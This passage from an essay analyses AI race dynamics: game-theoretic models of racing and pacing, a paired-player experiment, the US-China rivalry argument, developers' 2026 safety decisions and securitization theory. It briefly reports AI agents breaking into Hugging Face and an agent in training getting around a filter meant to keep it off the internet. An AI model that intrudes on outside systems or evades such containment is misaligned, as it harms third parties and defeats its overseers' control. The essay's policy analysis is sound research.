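Pacing also requires each firm to see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh let a firm hide a new model for a fixed time before deploying it. The firm can then speed up in secret and gain a lasting lead before its rival responds. With the figures above and a hazard of 7%, pacing survives only if new capabilities stay hidden for less than about two years. At 9% the limit is about six years, and above 10% pacing can survive any delay. An outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would shorten the delay if it worked inside the companies. Hostile armies would hardly admit each other's inspectors, and a military programme can stay secret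 for years.

If capability is already far ahead of safety, both firms keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and remaining exposed to disaster in the meantime. A conflict that delays an agreement by a few years could therefore make it unattainable.

Fudenberg and Koh write about firms, though they think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, the effect of conflict depends on which rate it changes. β rises when each side's progress does more harm to the other. If β goes from 10% to 15%, the lower threshold falls from 5% to 2.5%, so pacing becomes possible at a smaller hazard, because joint racing brings little benefit when each side's gains cancel the other's. But war also makes a state's own capability more valuable, which raises α. If α goes from 20% to 30% and β stays at 10%, the thresholds rise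 to 10% and 15%, and two rivals who could have paced at a hazard of 7% can no longer do so. If both rates rise by ten points, the lower threshold stays at 5% and the upper one rises to 15%. Pacing is then possible at the same hazard as before, but racing is ruled out only at a higher one.

### The prize for arriving first

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate the effect of competition. In the model, three AI laboratories go through a takeoff, from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up. A laboratory that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three have at stake.

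| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No advantage from finishing early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan also calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the hazard for a laboratory to accept it. Under a common rule, the laboratories together accept the delay if it lowers the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for getting their profits a month later. A laboratory in a race requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 make up for the later profits, 0.5 arise because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 come from the risk of losing the prize.

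These figures illustrate a scenario and don't estimate real laboratories. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability. Nothing else in the model could produce that much haste, so the prize had to account for most of it. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after making each laboratory count all the danger it creates closes 39%. The average is 65%, and it falls to 44% when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

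The sensitivity tests are more relevant to conflict than the headline result. In the baseline, the prize makes up half of what is at stake for the industry. Raising it to three quarters, as a struggle for military dominance might, increases the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%. Lowering it to a quarter reduces the chance to 49%. Competition in the baseline is already so intense that increasing it adds little risk, while easing it reduces the risk considerably.

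If only one of the three laboratories slows down, it helps much less than a rule for all of them. When one slows to the pace the common rule would set, the other two cut their research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

### Why a catastrophe may not deter

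Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large danger need not stop a race by itself. In his model, two players decide when to deploy an artificial general intelligence, and a catastrophe caused by either one harms both. Because each player suffers the harm whoever deploys, it cancels out of the comparison between deploying and waiting.

In a simplified example, deployment has a 50% chance of ending in a catastrophe in which each player loses 1,000, and a 50% chance of giving the player who deploys first a prize of 100. A player who deploys can expect 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450. If that player waits and the rival deploys instead, the player faces the same risk without a chance at the prize and can expect −500. Deploying is better by 50, and it would still be better by 50 if each player lost 10,000 in the catastrophe. Both players would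 prefer that nobody deployed, which would give each of them 0. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational players deploy anyway, and finds that this region widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

The calculation assumes that the rival will deploy regardless of what the first player does. If the rival would hold back as long as the first player did, waiting would be worth 0 and deploying would be worth −450. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), whose study Tan discusses, reach the opposite conclusion for players who have not yet started to race. They find that mutual restraint becomes a stable equilibrium when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that his model concerns a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to continue.

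The danger also cancels out only if it is the same whoever deploys. Suppose the rival is a little more careful and its deployment has a 40% chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, waiting has an expected payoff of −400, which is better than the −450 from deploying first. Deploying first is then better only if the loss from a catastrophe is less than 500, so the prospect of a large enough catastrophe again deters a government from deploying. Hostility matters here because a government that distrusts its enemy is likely to think the enemy's AI is more dangerous than its own, whether or not it is.

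Tan proposes to close the suicide region by making developers liable for unsafe deployment or by sharing the prize. Liability could work for a company in a country with functioning courts. No court could collect damages on that scale from a great power, so states would have to rely more on sharing the prize.

### An experiment with paired players

Few researchers have tested this on people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 participants through an online platform and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. Two safe players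 earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. When the choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6.

A game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. But a winner who had played unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe rounds multiplied by a maximum, which the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

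| Maximum setback risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the predictions that players would choose unsafe development less often at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general taste for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers later added the 10% group, which played unsafe significantly more often, so risk level mattered somewhat, but raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference.

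They then looked for other patterns and found that a player was more likely to choose unsafe development if the opponent had just done so. In one analysis, an unsafe choice by the opponent more than doubled the odds that the player would choose unsafe development next. In the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others overall, the effect was smaller and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

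The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices, which the paper's title emphasises, is even weaker. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, a player further behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. That effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The opponent's last move is a better-supported explanation for unsafe choices than either race position or the difference between the two higher risk levels, but all these patterns came from exploratory analysis and need a new test.

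The experiment provides little evidence about conflict. Every participant had a rival, so the researchers can't compare racing with working alone, and nothing made some pairs more hostile than others. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI takeover would hurt everyone. Players who retaliated also risked nothing beyond the points at stake. If people do copy a rival's unsafe choices, though, one reckless government could lead others to lower their standards, even if their opinion of the danger hasn't changed.

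### Whether a lead buys time for safety

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner argues for racing on the grounds that a long lead would leave the United States time for alignment work. His argument depends on several premises.

One argument for racing is that the rival won't stop. Aschenbrenner expected China to make an all-out effort, and Tan's model shows why nobody would wait for such a rival. But in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival's speed depends on the leader's. If the US and China are in that range, an American decision to race could cause the Chinese effort that was meant to justify it.

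Time near the end must also be useful. Aschenbrenner thought researchers could learn most from systems close to superintelligence, and could use AI to speed up safety work. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 47% when the common rule allows a delay of up to 12 months in the end of the takeoff. This rough estimate depends on assumptions about how fast safety research progresses. Someone who thinks alignment will take decades would expect a year to help far less.

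The argument for racing holds only if racing widens the lead. If China matches each American increase in spending, both countries go faster and the gap stays the same. Theft could close the gap altogether, which is why Aschenbrenner wanted laboratories to tighten their security.

In the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, the winner's safety is the lead divided by enmity. This supports Aschenbrenner in one respect, since a longer lead allows the winner more safety. But racing makes the winner safer only if it raises the lead by a larger proportion than it raises enmity. If an American programme increases the lead from 0.2 to 0.3, while Chinese fear of it increases enmity from 0.4 to 0.6, the winner's safety stays at 0.5. If enmity rises to 0.8 instead, safety falls to 0.375 despite the longer lead.

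Finally, the leader has to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubted that the American government would. The leader must also know how long its lead is, which the Americans did not know in 1945. A lead over China doesn't protect an American company from its American competitors. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take over the effort, which could remove the pressure from domestic competition. If the companies remain separate, each may be afraid to slow down for safety even when the country's lead is long enough to allow it.

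Even if every premise holds, this argument is about how to act in an existing rivalry. It doesn't show that rivalry makes anyone safer. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead.

### What the models assume about states

In all these models except Fudenberg and Koh's, the prize for being first is a reason to hurry, and a military rival can make that prize larger. But nobody has measured enmity, so the models can't show how much a war would increase it. Armstrong and colleagues also cap enmity at 1, where defeat is as bad as a disaster. A government that thought defeat was worse would fall outside their model and run even greater risks.

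Governments may also consider harms that firms ignore. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that count only their own lost profits, and they note that pacing would be easier if the firms also counted the harm to society. A government that counts the lives of its citizens should therefore slow down at a lower hazard than a company would, but only if its leaders believe the hazard is real. In most of the models every player knows how dangerous the technology is, while the American and Chinese governments may disagree about whether misaligned AI is a danger at all.

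The players in these models can't steal from each other, sabotage each other or go to war. Fudenberg and Koh cite some writers who think that threats to destroy a rival's data centres could hold both sides to an agreement. The models don't include such threats, or the risk that carrying one out would start a war. They also assume that safety work always reduces speed or performance. An army that needs reliable weapons might find that some safety work makes its systems better, and rivalry would then be a reason to do more of it.

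The models represent catastrophe in general, not the three steps of a takeover, and they mostly leave out whether people could stop a misaligned system. A state that cut corners on alignment but guarded its computers well could therefore face a lower risk of takeover than its safety level suggests.

How much risk conflict adds also depends on how intense the competition already is. With the same lead of 0.2, if conflict raises enmity from 0.25 to 0.45, the chance of disaster rises from 20% to about 56%. If commercial rivalry has already brought enmity to 0.8, raising it to 1 increases the chance only from 75% to 80%.

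## Company competition and state rivalry as causes of haste

In the race models, developers who want to win cut back on safety, whether their rival is another company or a hostile government. Peace between states would end only the rivalry between governments, so how much it would help depends on how much of the haste in AI development that rivalry causes.

One source is companies competing with each other for customers and capital, and peace between states would not end that.

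Governments also seek an advantage over rival states. A defence ministry that expects an enemy to field AI weapons may ask developers to deliver sooner, or persuade the government to drop a safety rule that slows them down. Most of this pressure would disappear if the states stopped fearing each other.

The third source of haste is harder to classify because it comes partly from commerce and partly from conflict. Companies invoke a foreign rival to avoid regulation. Suppose a firm tells legislators that mandatory testing would give China the lead, they vote the bill down, and the firm sells an untested model. The firm wanted the revenue, but its argument worked because the legislators feared China. In a peaceful world, the firm would need another argument, such as jobs or the burden on start-ups, and might still win.

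The historian Niall Ferguson, writing for the Hoover Institution (2026), sees two barely controlled AI races, one among perhaps five companies and one between the two superpowers. Some researchers doubt that the superpowers are racing in the way American politicians describe.

### The China argument in American politics

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China, and what they wanted from it. The material includes testimony to Congress, advertisements, lobbying campaigns and submissions to government, along with the money and careers that connect companies, foundations and officials. Liu also presented much of it in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

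In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. He said OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors.

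In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to oppose the bill on the grounds that it would let China take the lead. A year later OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's plans for AI, using the rivalry to argue for building data centres faster and loosening copyright rules on training data.

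Companies have also cited China in support of opposite policies. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, warned that China could overtake America and called for tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls misguided and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they asked for a larger military AI budget, and both won large defence contracts. At least some of these companies seem to have chosen the policy first and cited China afterwards to justify it. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that presenting AI as an arms race wins American firms the backing of their own government and perhaps of others.

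Politicians of both parties already saw AI as a race against China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said she wanted to win against China. Altman, who testified there, asked for sensible regulation "that does not slow us down".

This evidence shows that companies often used the argument, but not how much effect it had. Measuring that effect would require comparing similar bills that companies fought with and without mentioning China, or studying industries where companies resist regulation but have no Chinese rival. Liu accepts that some advocates sincerely fear China. She also discloses that Transformer's main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, financed two of the think tanks she lists as influences on President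 Biden's policy.

### Whether China is racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh's other study, *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), examines the claim that China is competing with the United States to reach superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the companies trying to reach AGI are mostly American and are racing each other.

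In a Wire China article with Kristy Loke, Ó hÉigeartaigh bases this view on Chinese policy. Most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close, and China's leaders have not made it a national target. They want AI in factories, hospitals and offices, partly to move the economy away from cheap exports. The main national plan, the AI+ Initiative, is about this kind of adoption, and Liu points out that it never mentions AGI. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 commits China only to exploring ways to develop AGI. Liu adds that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state AGI project would need.

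Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write only that China is not racing "presently", and they expect China and the United States to go on competing in AI. Their evidence is mostly public, so it could miss a secret programme. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Chinese companies spend far less on it than American ones, but they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If the chips became available, their spending might rise even if their goals stayed the same.

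Others think the rivalry is real and dangerous. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's announcement of a 1 trillion yuan investment and a Reuters report that the authorities had told Chinese AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. The government would have less reason to worry about what its engineers might disclose abroad if it thought of AI only as a tool for factories.

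Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that China could still build it first. His argument depends on what China would do once its leaders understood the stakes, so evidence that they don't yet believe in AGI doesn't refute it. That evidence does mean that a slower American programme would have reduced security only slightly so far.

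Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang are more worried in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that officials who fear falling behind could accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues quote their comparison with the Cold War, when some people thought defeat by the Soviet Union would be worse than the risk of nuclear war. Wang, as head of Scale AI, had an interest in this fear. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, he ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America had to win the AI war.

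Both sides could be partly right, because haste depends on what decision-makers believe. Axios reported in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials had come back to China. If officials believe they are in a race, they will hurry even if China isn't racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that this belief could be self-fulfilling, since Chinese leaders who see America racing may decide they have to race too.

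The belief hasn't guided every American decision. Rendall and colleagues note that the government has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government that put winning above everything else would be unlikely to do. Public funding is also small compared with private investment. The Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The government affects the leading companies' speed more through the rules it sets than through the money it pays them.

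### What the developers decided in 2026

Several decisions companies made in 2026 are better evidence than general statements, because they had to explain why they were slowing down or refusing to.

The clearest case in 2026 of commercial competition weakening a safety commitment came in February, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The race models follow the same reasoning, since in them a developer can take time for safety only when its lead is long enough. The condition applies to competitors of any nationality, and Anthropic's closest competitors were American, so peace with China would not have given it the lead it wanted.

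In August, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down without waiting for anyone else. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

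OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet and put questions to an outside chatbot. The company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

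OpenAI paused because of how its own systems behaved, even though it had American and Chinese competitors at the time. This counts against the view that competition leaves companies no choice. But the August pauses lasted weeks, and a company whose software has just attacked another firm also has to think about lawsuits, regulators and customers. A year-long pause before any accident would be a much harder test of whether companies can stop despite competition.

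On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

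Neither company promised to slow down alone. Outside evaluators slow a developer only a little, but a slower pace could lose it customers unless its competitors slowed too. Domestic competitors therefore mattered first, since coordination within the industry would involve mostly American companies. Amodei's call for global cooperation shows that he thought industry coordination wouldn't be enough. American companies that slowed down together would still have to worry about China catching up, especially if they kept to a slower pace for long.

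The Pacing the Frontier letter put more weight on rivalry between states. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the letter, which urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. They also cite critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow, who warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms and their profits. That objection would still apply if the United States and China reconciled completely.

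*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that on 15 September Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model on its own over safety concerns. He named no competitor as an obstacle. A month earlier, though, he had written in favour of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", in an essay that Rendall and colleagues quote. He thus treated foreign rivalry as a reason for faster progress in general, but Meta delayed a particular release because of its own concerns.

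President Trump gave the plainest argument for haste based on foreign rivalry. In mid-September, while the companies were discussing a slowdown, he declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and added that America was leading China.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal safety controls and outside audits, arranged in four layers. Gan points out that the accord includes no penalties and leaves each company free to develop AI as fast as it likes.

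The audits could still help if they led companies to do more safety work. Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much. In its baseline, laboratories use 5% of their computing power for safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a rule raised every laboratory's safety share to 25%, the chance would fall only to about 54%, because the laboratories would feel safer and race harder, raising the share they use for capability from 50% to 75%, the most the rule allows. If they also agreed on a common pace, the chance would be about 4%.

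All the signatories are American companies, so the government could have asked them for a shared speed limit without a treaty. A common limit would not have put any signatory behind the others, so commercial competition was not the obstacle. The government did not want to slow the country down. Trump's reasons included rivalry with China, but he also dislikes regulation in general, and the accord does not show which mattered more.

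Little has followed so far. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). It is too early to tell whether outside audits will change what the companies release.

### How much of the haste comes from states

Gan's model contains no foreign rivals, yet its laboratories still race. It can therefore show that company competition is enough to cause dangerous haste, but not that nothing else contributes. Gan fitted the strength of commercial competition to an assumed speed, so if part of the real pressure comes from Washington, it would be included in that strength.

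In Gan's results, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. A Chinese developer that joined three American ones as a fourth equal competitor would add 6 percentage points. This is a crude way to represent a rival state, which may provoke fear of conquest as well as of lost sales. Still, a foreign competitor adds less risk when there are already many domestic ones.

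The share of haste due to state rivalry also depends on how one counts, because the causes overlap. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers would test a new model for six months without competition, and that competition shortens the testing as follows.

| Situation | Months of testing |
|---|---|
| No competition | 6 |
| Companies compete, states at peace | 2 |
| States compete, companies do not | 3 |
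| Both compete | 1 |
| Companies compete, states at peace, and a law requires testing | 4 |

Together, the two kinds of competition cut testing from six months to one. If the states made peace and the companies went on competing, testing would rise to two months, so peace would recover a fifth of the loss. State rivalry without company competition would cut testing by three months, which would make it seem responsible for three-fifths of the loss. Both calculations are correct, but only the first compares the present world with a more peaceful one, in which the companies would still compete for the same customers.

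The result changes in the last row. If legislators rejected a testing law only because they feared China, the law would also pass under peace, and testing would rise from one month to four. State rivalry would then account for three fifths of the loss, even though it puts little direct pressure on the companies, mainly because it would block a law that could have restrained them.

State rivalry can obstruct other remedies in the same way. In Gan's model, laboratories that published all their findings at once would slow down as much as they would under a common rule, because none could get ahead. But published findings also reach foreign developers, so a government worried about China would try to stop publication, and the domestic race would continue.

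The decisions of 2026 suggest that direct pressure from state rivalry causes a minority of the haste at the leading American companies, perhaps between a tenth and a quarter. Nobody has measured the share, so this range is a judgment, based mainly on Anthropic's February policy, the order in which Amodei and Altman were willing to act, and how little the developers depend on public money. The estimate doesn't apply to armies, which hurry mainly because of other armies.

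Counting the regulations that fear of China has blocked would raise state rivalry's share of the haste, possibly above half, but nobody can say by how much. American companies also fought regulation with arguments about innovation and cost, which a business-friendly government might have accepted even without the rivalry. Executives' public reasons may differ from their real ones, especially when they want something from the government they are addressing. The intentions of China's leaders are even harder to establish from outside, and could change within months if those leaders came to believe that AGI was close.

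## Treating AI as a national security matter, and what happens to misalignment

Fear of China influences which AI laws pass in Washington, and it may also influence which dangers officials look for. A government that sees AI mainly as a contest with another state will worry about theft, sabotage and defeat, while one that sees it as a danger to everybody may worry more about systems that nobody can control. International relations scholars have a theory about how governments come to see a problem one way or the other.

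### Securitization, militarization and regulation

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They define it as "the move that takes politics beyond the established rules of the game" (quoted in E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?*). Someone with authority declares that something people value, usually the state, faces a threat to its survival, and asks for measures that people would normally reject. The move succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it.

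The theory is about how people treat a danger, which can depend on more than the number of people it kills. Gideon Futerman gives an example in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024). If a country's coal plant kills ten people a year in a neighbouring country, nobody expects the neighbour to bomb the plant, but if the country fires a missile that kills five people there, bombing the launch site becomes a real possibility.

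Buzan and Wæver later used the word macrosecuritization for cases in which the thing under threat is larger than a state, such as a civilisation or a bloc like the "free world" of the Cold War. In debates about AI, the thing under threat is usually humanity.

Securitization is easily confused with militarization and ordinary regulation. Militarization means that armed forces adopt a technology, which they can do without any talk of emergency, as when an army buys translation software from its regular budget. Ordinary regulation weighs a danger against other interests. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) places a milder, risk-based form of securitization between regulation and full securitization, in which people call for precautions against possible harm without naming an enemy.

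| Approach | What officials want to protect | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | Several interests, traded off against each other | Developers report test results, as drug makers do |
| Risk-based securitization | Something valuable that future conditions could harm | Wider safety margins before any accident has happened |
| National securitization | The nation, against a named enemy | A secret state programme to build superintelligence first |
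| Macrosecuritization | Humanity | A worldwide halt to training the most powerful systems |
| Militarization | Fighting power | An army uses AI to choose targets |

### Why states fail to act for humanity

Nathan Sears's doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), examines why states so often leave threats to humanity in place. No world government can act on humanity's behalf, so the great powers decide how to respond. Sears described two competing accounts of each threat, one in which humanity is in danger and states must restrain themselves together, and another in which the nation is in danger and must stay ahead of its rivals. When leaders adopt the national account, they fear each other more than they fear the shared danger.

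He thought three conditions determine which account prevails: how stable the balance of power is, what the most influential domestic groups want, and what leaders believe about the threat. Conflict between states can unsettle the balance of power, strengthen armies and arms makers at home, and make leaders more suspicious.

Sears examined ten attempts to rally states against a threat to humanity: international control of atomic energy, the spread of nuclear weapons, a ban on nuclear weapons, nuclear winter, biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming, the later "climate emergency", biodiversity loss and AI. He studied atomic energy (1942 to 1946), biological weapons (1968 to 1972) and AI (from 2014) in depth. He counted an attempt as a failure if somebody with a reasonable claim to authority warned of an existential threat and proposed a solution, but states did too little to reduce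 or neutralise the danger. Futerman lists four of the ten as at least partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons.

Whether a case counts as a success is a matter of judgment. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) concludes that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded, although a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons has been in force since 1970. Ten cases are also too few for statistical analysis. Agreement among the great powers explains little because it is almost the same thing as success, so the three conditions behind that agreement matter more.

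### A failure: the Baruch Plan

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for international action to prevent the destructive use of atomic energy. American officials then designed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous stages of nuclear production, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of the scheme to the United Nations, adding penalties for violators that no great power could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working.

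The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban the weapons and destroy existing ones. Baruch's order would have required the Soviets to admit inspectors and abandon their own programme while the Americans still had bombs, whereas the Soviet order would have required the Americans to disarm before they could be sure that nobody else was building a bomb. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition kept it from taking effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

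Sears's theory fits this history well. According to Matthew Rendall, co-author of *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, President Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb called for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. But even if both men had believed that the bomb threatened everyone, the dispute over who should disarm first might have defeated the plan, because neither side could safely go first.

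Futerman thinks an agreement on AI would be easier in this respect, because nobody has superintelligence to give up yet. But American companies lead in 2026, and a halt would freeze their lead, which is the kind of arrangement the Soviets refused in 1946.

### A partial success: biological weapons

In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating a ban on biological weapons separately from the harder question of chemical ones. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other states signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons.

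They did this during the Cold War, with American troops fighting in Vietnam. So great powers can be hostile in general and still agree about one danger. National interest also helped produce the agreement. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first gave up these weapons for reasons of national security and only then negotiated the treaty, and that the United States wanted to keep the weapons from spreading to its adversaries. This counts against any theory in which national security and the security of humanity always compete.

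The success was limited. The convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme after signing it. Biological weapons were also fairly easy to give up, because the great powers had nuclear weapons and expected little extra military benefit from them. They expect a great deal of military benefit from AI, so the atomic case is the closer comparison.

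### How a dangerous technology becomes hard to give up

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2026), which builds on Sears, Rendall asks why nuclear weapons are still in place. In his EA Forum summary, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, he attributes their survival to two features.

The Collingridge dilemma is that when a technology is new, people disagree about how dangerous it is, so they don't stop it. By the time they agree, armies, industries and alliances depend on it, and it is hard to remove. In the 1940s, leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of the atomic bomb, but they had not convinced the people who could have established it.

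The other is what Rendall calls the "tragedy of the uncommons", in which people neglect disasters that are rare but enormous. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent, but make the war that comes when deterrence finally fails far worse. Suppose the chance of failure is 1% a year (an invented figure). A leader who governs for four years runs a risk of about 4%, while over a century the risk is about 63%. Each successive leader may find the risk acceptable, until deterrence fails. Voters put little pressure on them to stop. Surveys found that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's main problems. They thought of it as distant and beyond their control. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, had also blamed the lack of easy solutions for the delay.

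Rendall says only that the argument may apply to AI. He doubts the contrast many writers draw between nuclear danger, which lasts as long as the weapons do, and misalignment, which would end once researchers solved it. In his view, alignment may need endless work, like the fight against disease in general, and a solution might stop working. If he is right, a government could face a small chance of losing control every year and always have a reason to carry on.

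Conflict would make this trap harder to escape, since a state that relies on AI to defend itself can't switch it off without exposing itself to its enemy. However, people have little to remind them of the danger of nuclear weapons, because none has exploded in war since 1945, while AI systems already misbehave in public, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Frequent small failures could keep people aware of the danger of AI before a large one happens, unless people get used to them.

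### From national framing to neglected misalignment

Sears's theory implies that rivalry makes misaligned AI more dangerous by directing governments' attention elsewhere. That argument has four premises.

**Some officials treat AI as a matter of national survival.** Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts by officials, technical experts and journalists, using thirty categories. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, mentioned China 696 times in its 2019 report. President Biden's 2023 executive order was much closer to ordinary regulation.

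| Share of all coded passages | Biden's order (2023) | Commission's report (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |

The gap could come from each body's job or from the party in power. Texts from Donald Trump's first term were mostly about threats, and texts from Joe Biden's term were mostly about risks, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the evidence on this point inconclusive.

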